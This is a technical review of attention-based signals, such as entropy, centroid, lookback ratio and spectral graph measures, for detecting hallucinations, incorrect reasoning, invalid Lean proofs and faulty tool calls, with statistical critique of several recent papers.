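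Dividing by the maximum, $H_i / \ln N$, puts every value between 0 and 1, but for some heads it introduces a dependence on length. A head that always spreads its weight evenly over the last ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3 at any length. Its normalized entropy falls from 0.50 at 100 tokens to 0.33 at 1,000, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. It is safer to compare tokens at the same position or to include answer length in the baseline.

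Researchers usually average over heads as well, and the result depends on whether they do this before or after computing the entropy. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the weights of all heads in a layer, then computes the entropy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) computes each head's entropy, then averages the results. Suppose two heads each put all their weight on one token but choose different tokens. The first method gives 0.69 and the second gives 0, because the first also counts differences between heads as spread. *The Deterministic Horizon* also uses base-2 logarithms, which give entropy in bits and make the values 1.44 times as large as they would be with natural logarithms.

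### Lookback ratio, centroid and query-key score

Lookback Lens, which Chuang and colleagues published in 2024, starts from the idea that a model attends less to its input when it makes things up. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*. It compares the attention weight on the generated answer with the weight on the prompt, then trains a linear classifier on these ratios. If the first $M$ tokens are the prompt, the same information is in the share of weight that falls on them:

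$$R_i = \sum_{j \le M} a_{ij}$$

The ratio of generated to prompt weight is then $(1 - R_i)/R_i$.

This share falls as the answer grows. With a prompt of 100 tokens and perfectly even attention, $R_i$ is 0.5 once the text reaches 200 tokens and 0.1 once it reaches 1,000. Using the average weight per token in each region corrects for this:

$$R_i' = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{prompt}} + \bar{a}_{\text{generated}}}$$

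$R_i'$ is 0.5 at any length when attention is spread evenly, but it still depends on the wording of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave three models a template with extra instructions, the final token attended more to the instructions and about as much as before to the question and its options. The weight on the prompt can therefore change even when the model attends no more to the question.

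The centroid is the average position that a token attends to. In *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply it to reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace and then a short solution. For each token $i$ of the solution, they keep only the weights on the $T$ tokens of the trace and rescale them to sum to 1. With $\tilde{a}_{ij}$ for the rescaled weights, the centroid is

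$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{j}{T}\,\tilde{a}_{ij}$$

A centroid near 0 means that the token attends to the beginning of the trace, and a centroid near 1 means that it attends to the end. Values in the middle are ambiguous, because a token that splits its weight equally between positions 0.2 and 0.8 has a centroid of 0.5, and so does a token that attends evenly to the whole trace.

Two scores summarize how the centroid moves. Let $x_i = i/A$ be the position of token $i$ in a solution of $A$ tokens. The first score is the correlation between $x$ and $y$, which is high if later solution tokens attend to later parts of the trace. It ignores distance, so a centroid that creeps steadily from 0.50 to 0.52 gets a perfect 1. The second score measures how closely the centroid keeps pace with the solution:

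$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}(y_i - x_i)^2}$$

Even a centroid that stays at 0.5 gets about 0.71 on this score, so 0.75 would be less impressive than it looks.

Unlike entropy, a query-key score, $q_i \cdot k_j$ for two chosen tokens, does not inherently depend on length, because no other tokens enter the calculation. However, each head has its own scale, so a head with large vectors would dominate an average of raw scores. Researchers therefore tend to choose a single head, which creates a selection problem.

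### Attention sinks

Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head must distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put much of it on the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues described these "attention sinks" in 2024, and Guo and colleagues cite them as an example of attention concentrating on a small set of positions as a text gets longer.

An attention sink can dominate measures that average over all tokens. If a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over 999 others, its entropy is 1.88 nats. If the first token's share drops to 60%, the entropy rises to 3.44 nats, although attention to the other tokens is still uniform. A centroid computed over the whole text would move from 0.10 to 0.20. A sink can also distort the lookback ratio, because the first token belongs to the prompt and a head that retrieves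 nothing can therefore appear to rely heavily on its input.

The usual remedy is to drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights. Chen and colleagues do this by keeping only the weights on the reasoning trace, which comes after the prompt. But rescaling also magnifies small amounts of attention. If only 5% of a solution token's attention weight is on the trace, the centroid is based on that 5% scaled up to 100%.

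The share of attention that goes to the reasoning can be fairly low. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) examined a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 15 GSM8K problems. At the final answer token, 29% of the attention went to the reasoning and 71% to the question. An attention sink at the start of the prompt may account for part of that 71%.

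### Forward movement in correct answers

Zhang and colleagues had already found heads whose attention moves through the written reasoning in order. Chen and colleagues asked whether this movement accompanies correct answers. They studied three small reasoning models on GSM8K. The layers they examined were well above the middle of the network, such as layer 22 of 32 in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so their evidence does not cover early layers.

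In correct solutions, the centroid tended to move forward through the trace as the model wrote the solution. Attention also returned repeatedly to a few passages, such as the problem's constraints, the plan and the conclusion. In the incorrect solutions shown in the paper, attention was scattered and the centroid stayed near one region.

The attention maps of all three models show a diagonal band when averaged over 100 correct solutions per model. On MATH500, a harder set of competition problems, the average of 40 correct solutions shows a broader and less regular band. The paper gives only individual examples for incorrect solutions, with no average, so these maps do not show how much attention differs between correct and incorrect solutions.

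The human labels are better evidence. Three annotators judged whether solutions from the 8-billion-parameter model had the forward-moving, focused pattern. A solution counted only if all three agreed, which excluded 3 of the 200 solutions in the random sample and none in the balanced one.

| Sample | Correct, with pattern | Correct, without | Incorrect, with pattern | Incorrect, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
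| Random | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 |
| Balanced | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 |

Predicting "correct" when the pattern is present and "incorrect" otherwise gets 159 + 23 = 182 of the 197 random solutions right, or 92%. Always predicting "correct" gets 171 right, or 87%, so using the pattern adds only 11 right predictions. The difference is clearer in the balanced sample, where the pattern gets 94 of 100 right and a constant guess gets 50. The AUROC of a yes-or-no label is the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, which is 0.91 for the random sample and 0.94 for the balanced one.

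These values are high, but the random sample had only 26 incorrect solutions. The pattern was absent in 88% of them, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 96%. Of the 35 solutions without the pattern, 12 were correct, so about a third of the flags would be false alarms if a monitor flagged every such solution.

The larger problem is that the paper does not report whether the annotators knew which answers were correct. Judging whether a blurry heatmap looks orderly takes some interpretation, and someone who knows the answer is wrong may be more inclined to see disorder. The four categories combine correctness with the pattern, so the annotators may have judged both together. Repeating the annotation with correctness hidden would take little work and would show whether knowing it had affected their judgments.

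The automatic scores could have avoided this problem because they don't require people to judge the maps. However, Chen and colleagues give no AUROC for them and use them mainly to choose examples for steering the model. Half of the combined score also depends on labels from other language models, such as GPT-5, which marked passages of the trace as good or bad. Success with the combined score therefore would not show that attention alone is enough.

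Even with blind labels, the pattern might reflect something visible in the text. A model that restates its reasoning in order will probably attend to each passage as it restates it, which moves the centroid forward. If the trace has many false starts, there is no clear order to follow. In one failure that the paper reproduces in full, the trace switches between 22 and 35 as the answer and repeats "Wait" many times. A simple count of such words might have flagged it too. Chen and colleagues did not compare the pattern with a surface baseline, or compare right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so we can't tell how much attention adds to what the text already shows.

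### Entropy and wrong answers

Wang and colleagues looked for a link between entropy and the correctness of the final answer in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. The model answered multiple-choice questions about science (SciQ), mathematics (MathQA) and logic (LogiQA), and the prompt asked it to identify the relevant facts first. The researchers measured entropy at layers 3, 14 and 22 as the model wrote, and sampled 101 evenly spaced tokens from each response to align responses of different lengths.

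Average entropy separated correct from incorrect responses poorly. The fall in entropy near the end was only slightly clearer in correct responses. The standard deviation of entropy within each response separated them better. It was higher for incorrect responses on all three benchmarks, and the difference was statistically significant at layers 3 and 22 on each.

For SciQ, the paper gives the size of the difference as Cliff's delta. This is the chance that a random incorrect response fluctuates more than a random correct one, minus the chance that it fluctuates less. Adding 1 and halving the result converts it to an AUROC:

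$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

The deltas of 0.42, 0.14 and 0.45 correspond to AUROCs of 0.71 at layer 3, 0.57 at layer 14 and 0.73 at layer 22. The early-layer feature was therefore about as good as the late-layer one, and both were better than the middle-layer one. This is a moderate signal, well below the 0.91 from the human labels, but it is measured automatically, without anyone judging heatmaps.

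Response length could produce some of this signal. If attention were perfectly even, entropy would equal the logarithm of the number of tokens so far. After a 100-token prompt, it would rise from 4.6 to 5.3 over a 100-token response, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and from 4.6 to 6.2 over a 400-token response, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The longer response's entropy would vary more than twice as much, even though attention is equally steady in both. Taking 101 tokens from each response does not remove this difference, because the entropies keep their original values. If the wrong responses were longer, length alone would explain some of their extra variation. Comparing correct and wrong responses within groups of similar length would show how much of the signal remains.

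Guo and colleagues report apparently stronger results on a different kind of task, in which models had to track an exact state through many moves, such as swapping neighbouring items in a list until it matched a target. They measured attention in five open models and correlated its entropy with accuracy at each step of the reasoning. The correlations ranged from −0.68 to −0.74, so steps with more diffuse attention tended to be less accurate. In Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation was −0.42 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.74 in the last quarter.

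But accuracy falls as a puzzle gets deeper, and entropy rises as the text gets longer, so the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that entropy grows partly because its maximum rises. They argue that the rising maximum can't account for all of the growth, because entropy rose by at least 0.023 bits per step, which they say is faster than the maximum rises once $t$ exceeds 50.

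That comparison seems to treat each reasoning step as one token, but a step takes dozens of tokens, and each one raises the maximum possible entropy. Responses from Llama-3.3-70B averaged about 1,400 tokens. After a 200-token prompt, for example, the maximum would rise by 3 bits over such a response, from 7.6 to 10.6. The measured entropy, at 0.023 bits per step, would rise by only 0.7 bits over 30 steps. The growing text could therefore explain the whole increase in measured entropy.

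In the same study, Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted how many positions it takes to cover 95% of the attention weight. The number rose from about 32 in a context of 2,000 tokens to about 140 in one of 32,000, but as a share of the context it fell from 1.6% to 0.4%, so attention became more concentrated relative to the text available.

Length may not explain the whole correlation. The stronger relation in later layers could reflect a difference in how the model retrieves the state, or entropy in those layers could follow length more closely. Comparing correct and incorrect steps at the same depth would help distinguish these explanations. In Guo and colleagues' error model, growth in entropy accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors needed to fit the data. They attribute the other 89% to declining attention to the relevant tokens, which they did not measure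 separately.

### Shuffling the reasoning

A head may attend to the reasoning only because of its position in the text, so a high share of attention there does not show that the content matters. Basu and Chakraborty test for this with a shuffled baseline. They give a model its own reasoning twice, once as written and once with the sentences in random order, and measure attention from the final answer token to the reasoning each time. Both versions have the same sentences, length and position, so any difference in attention must come from the order.

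The test covered three models on five tasks, with 50 examples per task. The paper reports an "attention drop" for each version but never defines it, so the absolute numbers are hard to interpret. The gap between versions is easier to use. On GSM8K, the drop for Qwen3-0.6B was 23% with both the original and shuffled orders. For Qwen3-8B, it was 26% with the original order and 19% after shuffling. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 9% and 3%, respectively.

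Basu and Chakraborty treat a gap of at least 7 percentage points as a sign that the model processes the meaning of its reasoning, a threshold they chose after seeing a break in the results. The two larger models reached it on four of the five tasks, and the smallest reached it on none. For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop remained after shuffling, even on the tasks where it reached the threshold, so without the baseline one could have mistaken the whole drop for attention to meaning.

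A gap of zero is hard to interpret because the shuffled sentences contain the same facts, so a model that used each sentence but ignored their order would show no gap. Qwen3-0.6B may be an example, since removing single sentences changed its answer on GSM8K 55% of the time. A large gap is also ambiguous, because the model may be reacting to the oddness of shuffled text. Basu and Chakraborty did not compare gaps for correct and incorrect answers, so their result distinguishes between two explanations of attention but does not yet provide a predictor of quality.

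The same control would be useful for the centroid. One could shuffle the sentences of a reasoning trace, leave the solution unchanged and recompute the attention. If the centroid still moved smoothly forward, that would show that it depends on position, whereas jumps back and forth to the sentences' new locations would show that it depends on content.

### Uncertainty-aware heads

Averaging over heads can hide a signal that only a few heads carry. Vazhentsev and colleagues illustrate this with a question about what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. Llama-3.1 8B answered a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 gave a lot of weight to the immediately preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Most other heads gave little weight to the preceding token anywhere.

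They call heads like this uncertainty-aware and use a simple rule to find them. In each layer, they take the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. For an answer of $N$ tokens,

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{h}_{i,i-1}$$

On TruthfulQA questions, the chosen head gave visibly more weight to the preceding token in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Averaging over all heads in the layer largely removed the difference. The difference was also small two tokens back and close to zero beyond that.

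The drop has more than one possible cause. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head that puts less weight on the preceding token must put more on other tokens. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a model making things up relies more on general expectations and less on the immediate context. The weight could also move to a sink or to a useful passage further back, and measuring only the preceding token's weight can't distinguish these cases.

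Their full method, RAUQ, combines the head's weights with the model's confidence. If $s_i$ is the probability of token $i$, the running confidence in a layer is

$$c_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)\,a^{h^*}_{i,i-1}\,c_{i-1}$$

starting from $c_1 = s_1$. Low confidence in one token thus lowers the score of the next, to the extent that the head links them. The method averages $-\log c_i$ over the answer and takes the highest value across the middle third of the layers. With $\alpha = 1$, the attention term disappears and what remains is the average negative log-probability, an ordinary surface baseline.

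Attention alone can be compared with the full method using the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much answer quality improves when the system withholds its most doubtful answers. Random withholding gives 0 and perfect withholding gives 1. An older method, Attention Score, averages the logarithms of attention weights without choosing heads. For Llama-3.1 8B, it had a mean ratio of 0.069 over twelve datasets. Ignoring the prompt tokens and choosing heads raised this to 0.144, and the full method reached 0.413.

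On GSM8K, the dataset closest to reasoning, choosing heads did not help. The original Attention Score had a ratio of 0.209, the version with chosen heads 0.197 and the full method 0.323. Most of the full method's improvement there came from adding token probabilities and carrying confidence forward.

Attention still contributes to the full method, since removing it often made the results substantially worse. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave it less weight in models trained to follow instructions, setting $\alpha$ to 0.9 rather than the 0.2 they used for base models, so the token's own confidence provides most of the score. For those models they also replaced the probability with a measure based on output entropy. When they replaced the attention weights with scores from another method of attributing outputs to inputs, average performance fell by only 0.4%. The benefit may therefore come from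 measuring how much each token depends on the one before it, which attention weights do with little computation.

### Choosing the best of many heads

Vazhentsev and colleagues' rule chooses attention heads without using correctness labels. Choosing a head by how well it separates right from wrong answers is riskier, because some heads will look good by chance.

Take 50 correct answers, 50 incorrect ones and 1,024 heads, as in Llama-2-7B. Suppose that every head is uninformative and that the heads are independent. The AUROC of one such head averages 0.5, and its standard deviation over repeated samples is

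$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_2 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_2}} = \sqrt{\frac{101}{12 \times 50 \times 50}} \approx 0.058$$

The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best head will therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 3.25 × 0.058 = 0.69. On new answers, its AUROC will drop back to 0.5. If the researcher also accepts heads for which a low score means "correct", the best result rises to about 0.70, and trying several features per head raises it further.

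An AUROC of 0.69 is close to what Wang and colleagues' entropy measure reached on SciQ, but that study examined only three layers and averaged over heads, so it had far fewer chances to find a high score by luck. Real heads are also not independent, but if 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent ones, the best would still reach about 0.65 by chance. Using more answers lowers this chance score much further. With 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, the best of 1,024 useless heads would score about 0.56.

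The remedy is to choose the head on one set of questions and test it on another. A researcher with too few questions to split can repeatedly shuffle the labels, rerun the search over all 1,024 heads, and record the best AUROC from each run. The AUROC of the head chosen with the real labels should clearly exceed these values. Shuffling the labels for that head alone is not enough, because it doesn't account for having picked the best of 1,024 heads.

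In their validity test, Tulchinskii and colleagues pick the best head on 600 examples, half true and half false, and test it on more than 1,000 others. A head's answer for each statement is whichever of "true" or "false" has the higher query-key score. The best of 1,024 heads with random answers would be right on about 57% of the 600 calibration examples, but would do no better than chance on the others. The chosen heads still outperformed the model's own output probabilities on those other examples by up to 14%, which chance selection cannot explain.

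A head can still learn a pattern specific to one dataset instead of logic. The ninth head in layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B was one of the heads that did well on the original puzzles. On PARARULE Plus, another logic dataset, it was right 71% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of steps, compared with 62% to 65% for the model's own answers. On a third dataset, it was right only 24% to 45% of the time. On a balanced two-way choice, 24% is far below chance, and reversing the head's verdicts would give 76%. The head was evidently responding to something in the statements, but the relation between that feature and validity had flipped. Tulchinskii and colleagues recommend calibrating with at least 400 varied questions, chosen so that phrasing does not give away the answer.

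These tests check whether a given statement is valid, which is simpler than judging a long solution. In *Think, Align, Select*, an undated short paper, Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues apply the score to whole solutions. They had Llama-3.1 8B write eight chains of reasoning for each problem and kept only problems with both right and wrong answers, so differences in difficulty between problems could not inflate the results. The method picks the chain whose last token has the highest query-key score with the end of the problem.

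On 259 problems from MATH-500, a head calibrated on the same dataset picked a correct chain 53.8% of the time, compared with 32.0% for a baseline that relied on consistency between the chains. When Obozov and colleagues calibrated the head on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, its success rate on MATH-500 fell to 40.2%. On 182 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, the score picked a correct chain 33.3% of the time at best, and the baseline did so 31.8% of the time.

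The MATH-500 result is the most direct evidence here that an attention feature can distinguish good from bad attempts at the same problem. It would be more convincing with a random-choice baseline, which the paper does not report. If 40% of chains were correct on average, picking one at random would be as accurate as using the head calibrated on the other dataset.

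## Treating attention as a graph

Entropy and the centroid each summarize one row of the attention table at a time, so they don't show how the links between tokens fit together, for example whether the last line of a proof connects back to its premises. Several researchers therefore treat the whole table as a graph, with tokens as nodes and attention weights setting the strength of the links. They summarize the graph with the eigenvalues of a matrix built from those links.

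### From attention weights to the Fiedler value

*Geometry of Reason* builds one graph per layer in four steps.

1. Run the text through the model and record the table of attention weights, $A$, for every head in the layer.
2. Average each table with its mirror image, $W = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^\top)$. Attention only runs from later tokens to earlier ones, so this halves each weight and makes the link count in both directions.
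3. Average $W$ over the heads.
4. Compute the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row of $W$.

An eigenvalue of $L$ is a number $\lambda$ for which $Lx = \lambda x$ has a nonzero solution $x$, called an eigenvector. The smallest eigenvalue of a graph Laplacian is always 0. The second smallest, called the Fiedler value, is 0 when the graph splits into parts with no links between them, and small when only weak links connect two parts.

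Take a text of three tokens. Token 2 gives 0.5 of its attention to token 1. Token 3 gives 0.2 to token 1, 0.3 to token 2 and 0.5 to itself. Halving the weights between different tokens gives links of 0.25 (tokens 1 and 2), 0.10 (1 and 3) and 0.15 (2 and 3), so

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.35 & -0.25 & -0.10 \\ -0.25 & 0.40 & -0.15 \\ -0.10 & -0.15 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.368 and 0.632, and the Fiedler value is 0.368. If token 3 instead puts 0.9 of its attention on itself and 0.05 on each of the others, the links become 0.25, 0.025 and 0.025, and the eigenvalues become 0, 0.075 and 0.525. The Fiedler value drops by about 80% because token 3 is now almost disconnected from the other two.

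A single token can have the same effect in a long text. No later token attends to the last one, so its links add up to half of the attention it gives to other tokens. For $n$ tokens, this limits the Fiedler value:

$$\lambda_2 \le \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{1 - a_{nn}}{2}$$

With 100 tokens, the Fiedler value cannot exceed 0.505. If the last token attends almost entirely to itself, the value is close to 0 even when the other tokens are strongly connected to each other. A low Fiedler value therefore does not necessarily mean that the reasoning as a whole is fragmented.

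### Measures that also use hidden states

*Geometry of Reason* uses three more measures that combine the graph with the layer's hidden states. Each eigenvector of $L$ is a pattern that assigns one number to every token. The larger a pattern's eigenvalue, the more its numbers differ between strongly linked tokens. Any set of hidden states is a mixture of these patterns.

The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) is the share of the mixture that comes from the upper half of the patterns. If $\hat{X}_m$ is the component of the hidden states along pattern $m$ and $K$ is the middle of the list, then

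$$\text{HFER} = \frac{\sum_{m > K} \lVert \hat{X}_m \rVert^2}{\sum_{m} \lVert \hat{X}_m \rVert^2}$$

The second three-token graph has the patterns (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −2) and (1, −1, 0), and only the last counts as high-frequency. Suppose each hidden state is a single number. If the three tokens have the values 1, 1 and 0, the two strongly linked tokens have equal values and the HFER is 0. If the values are 1, 0 and 1, those two tokens differ and the HFER is 0.25. The attention weights are the same in both cases, so the difference in HFER comes entirely from the hidden states.

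Smoothness compares the variation across links with the largest variation possible for hidden states of that size:

$$\text{smoothness} = 1 - \frac{\text{Tr}(X^\top L X)}{\lambda_{\max} \lVert X \rVert^2}$$

Spectral entropy measures how evenly the hidden states spread over the patterns, so it differs from the entropy of attention weights. Of the four measures, only the Fiedler value depends on attention alone, so good results with HFER, smoothness or spectral entropy could come partly or wholly from the hidden states.

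### Separating valid and invalid proofs

Lean is a programming language for formal proofs, and its compiler checks every step. *Geometry of Reason* used 454 Lean proofs of competition problems from the MiniF2F benchmark. The author ran the same proofs through seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and computed the graph measures at each layer.

The best measure for each model differed greatly between valid and invalid proofs, with a Cohen's *d* between 2.09 (Mistral-7B) and 3.30 (Phi-3.5-mini). Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. If both groups followed normal curves with equal spread, these *d* values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.93 and 0.99. A single threshold classified 85.9% to 95.6% of proofs correctly, compared with about 57% for always answering "invalid".

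Those accuracies are optimistic, because the author chose the measure, layer and threshold on the same proofs used to measure accuracy. Nested cross-validation avoids this by making all three choices on four fifths of the proofs, measuring accuracy on the remaining fifth, and repeating the process until each fifth has been held out once. This gave accuracies of 82.8% to 85.9%. A single fixed split into training, validation and test proofs gave 73.6% to 83.5%.

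The measures were not consistently higher or lower for valid proofs. Invalid proofs were smoother in layers 8 to 13 of Llama-3.1-8B, although the paper describes valid proofs as smoother in every model. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 but higher at layer 27. The differences between valid and invalid proofs may be real, but they don't support a simple rule that sound reasoning produces a smooth graph.

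Some published values are also impossible under the published formulas. Smoothness has to lie between 0 and 1, yet the average for invalid proofs is 1.005 at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B and −0.144 at one layer of Phi-3.5-mini. The average Fiedler value for valid proofs in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B is 0.536, which is higher than the formula allows for any text of 15 tokens or more. About four fifths of the proofs had at least 50 tokens. The code probably computes something different from the formulas, so it is unclear which quantities separate valid proofs from invalid ones.

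### Authorship and revised labels

At first, people had written all 154 valid proofs and language models had written all 300 invalid ones, so a detector of human writing would have separated valid from invalid proofs perfectly.

The author then inspected proofs that the spectral method had accepted but Lean had rejected, and often found the mathematics sound. For example, one proof correctly shows with a single command that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, but Lean ran out of time checking it. Depending on the model, the author relabeled 33 to 51 rejected proofs as "valid", and the main results use these new labels.

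After relabelling, the number of proofs counted as valid among the same 454 ranges from 187 for Qwen2.5-7B to 205 for Llama-3.2-1B. A proof's validity does not depend on which model reads it, so the labels partly depend on the method they are supposed to test. For Llama-3.1-8B, the author relabelled 39 proofs. If the chosen threshold accepts all 39, restoring Lean's verdicts would lower accuracy from 94.1% to about 85.5%. Nested cross-validation does not solve this, because it also uses the revised labels.

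Two raters audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and found that 64.8% were logically sound and had failed only because of minor structural problems or missing imports. Another 21.5% had failed because of timeouts or syntax or version problems, and some of those may also be sound. The remaining 13.7% were incomplete proofs in which the model had admitted failure, which should not count as valid. The audit included no rejected proofs that the spectral method had also classified as invalid, so it can't show whether sound proofs were more common among those the method classified as valid.

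*Geometry of Reason* includes two controls for authorship. The first compares 16 relabelled proofs with 16 invalid ones, all written by language models and rejected by Lean. The Fiedler value at the last layer separated the two groups with a *d* of 1.30, but no other measure reached significance. The relabelled proofs were included because their graphs looked valid, so the Fiedler result is hard to interpret.

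The second control, which is more convincing, used 40 altered versions of human proofs, with steps deleted or wrong lemmas inserted. In Llama-3.2-1B, the alterations raised the average HFER at the last layer from 0.331 to 0.378 (*d* = 1.10) and lowered the average Fiedler value from 0.547 to 0.530 (*d* = 0.90). These effects correspond to AUROCs of about 0.78 and 0.74, so the measures respond to something other than authorship.

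In the main data, the average HFER at that layer was 0.332 for valid proofs and 0.450 for invalid ones, so damaging a human proof raised HFER by about 40% of that difference. Differences in authorship, length or the seriousness of the errors could account for the rest. Deleting a step also makes a text odder, whether or not it breaks the logic. Comparing these edits with equally large ones that keep the proof valid would help separate the effect of oddness from that of invalidity.

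### What the first layer can know

The layer curves point to another explanation. In Llama-3.2-1B, the largest effect was the Fiedler value in the first layer (*d* = 3.02). In Llama-3.1-8B, HFER had a *d* of 2.88 in the first layer, almost as high as the 3.00 at layer 30. Qwen2.5-0.5B also had its largest effect in the first layer.

At the first layer, the token vectors do not reflect any context, so the attention weights can depend only on which tokens occur and where. A large gap in the Fiedler value there must therefore come from vocabulary, word order or length. A simple text classifier might find the same gap, but the study did not test one.

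Proof length could explain the accuracy. As evidence against this, the paper reports that accuracy stayed between 91.1% and 97.8% across five groups of proofs sorted by length. But it does not report the share of valid proofs in each group, so always guessing the more common label might do nearly as well in some groups.

Results by difficulty are more informative, because Cohen's *d* does not depend on the share of valid proofs. For Llama-3.1-8B, *d* was 6.69 for proofs with one tactic (a proof command), 3.29 for two or three, 2.09 for four to six and 1.31 for seven or more. The last group contains 206 of the 454 proofs, and its *d* corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82, which is still a substantial signal but much weaker than the headline figure.

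### Reranking proofs and informal mathematics

A proof-search experiment avoids the authorship problem. The model writes 16 proofs of each theorem, a score picks one, and the success rate is the share of theorems for which the chosen proof works. All 16 come from the same model and concern the same theorem, so neither authorship nor difficulty can help. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Score used to choose | Success rate | AUROC |
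|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.4% | not given |
| Log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Token entropy | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| Log-probability and HFER | 37.1% | 0.988 |

Selecting proofs by HFER gave a higher success rate than selecting by log-probability, although HFER's AUROC was lower. The success rate depends only on the top-ranked proof for each theorem, and log-probability can rank most pairs correctly while still placing a fluent but wrong proof first. The author thinks HFER detects some of these wrong proofs, which would also explain why the two scores work best together.

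HFER's lead of 4.4 percentage points over log-probability would be about 21 theorems if the search covered all 488 problems in MiniF2F. For Phi-3.5-mini, HFER raised the success rate from 31.2% to 37.8%. These gains have no error bars, but they are still the paper's best evidence that a graph measure helps judge reasoning. However, HFER relies on hidden states, and the author did not try reranking with the Fiedler value alone.

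The method also needs fewer labels than an ordinary probe. With 50 labelled proofs for calibration, HFER reached an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.949 for a linear probe on hidden states with 363 labels. With no labels, HFER reached 0.923. The abstract's claim that HFER achieves 98% of a fully supervised probe's AUROC "with zero labels" refers to the version calibrated with 50 labels.

The signal was still present in ordinary written mathematics, but it was much weaker than in Lean proofs. On 227 solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems, the largest effect in Llama-3.2-1B was a *d* of 0.78 for the Fiedler value at layer 14, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. A threshold classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, compared with 76.6% for always choosing the more common label, a difference of about one solution. On a balanced sample of 106 solutions, accuracy was 68.4%.

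The author also thinks attention design determines which measure works best. Mistral-7B limits attention to the most recent 4,096 tokens, and its best measure was smoothness rather than HFER. But typical proofs had fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the limit would not have removed any links. Phi-3.5-mini, which the study lists as having no such limit, also did best with smoothness.

### Flagging faulty tool calls

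The same four measures can be applied to agents, which are language models that act by calling external programs. Noël (2026), who also wrote *Geometry of Reason*, used them in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* to try to detect calls with invented function names or wrong parameters. In the main comparison, three models each made 1,000 calls, of which 20% to 22% were faulty.

In the headline result, a threshold on smoothness at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B flagged 213 of 217 faulty calls (98.2%), but only 23.6% of the calls it flagged were faulty. It therefore flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, including roughly 690 of the 783 valid ones. Flagging 900 calls at random would have caught about 90% of the faults. The AUROC was 0.541, barely above chance, so this measure is little use by itself.

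Combinations of five measures did much better, with AUROCs of 0.900 for Mistral-7B, 0.875 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.845 for Llama-3.1-8B. The Mistral combination caught 82.1% of faulty calls, and 60.5% of the calls it flagged were faulty. Three of its five measures came from early layers (1, 3 and 5 of 32).

These AUROCs may be too high. Four measures at 32 layers give 128 features and about 265 million possible sets of five. Noël mentions a held-out calibration set, but the detection counts cover all 207 of Mistral's faulty calls, so the scored calls seem to include those used to choose the features. The comparison with supervised probes is also indirect, because the probe results come from another study.

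### The eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix

In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) keep the direction of attention by computing a Laplacian for each head without averaging the attention matrix with its transpose. They take the largest eigenvalues from every head, compress them to 512 numbers and train a logistic-regression probe on them to predict whether the answer is correct.

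Because tokens can't attend to later ones, each attention table is triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are the numbers on its diagonal, so no further calculation is necessary. For token $i$ in a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{T - i + 1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui} - a_{ii}$$

This is the average attention the token receives from itself and all later tokens, minus its attention to itself. In the first three-token example, token 1 receives weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.57, so its eigenvalue is 0.57 − 1 = −0.43. The other two eigenvalues are −0.10 and 0.

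These eigenvalues show whether a token receives more attention from later tokens than it gives itself. Despite their name, they do not measure connectivity as the Fiedler value does. Two attention tables with the same diagonal and column totals have the same eigenvalues, even if they link different tokens.

Binkowski and colleagues tested three models on six question-answering datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, their method's AUROC ranged from 0.79 to 0.89. The eigenvalues of the raw attention table, which are the weights each token gives itself, gave 0.77 to 0.84. Attention received from later tokens therefore adds useful information, although the simpler feature did slightly better on TruthfulQA.

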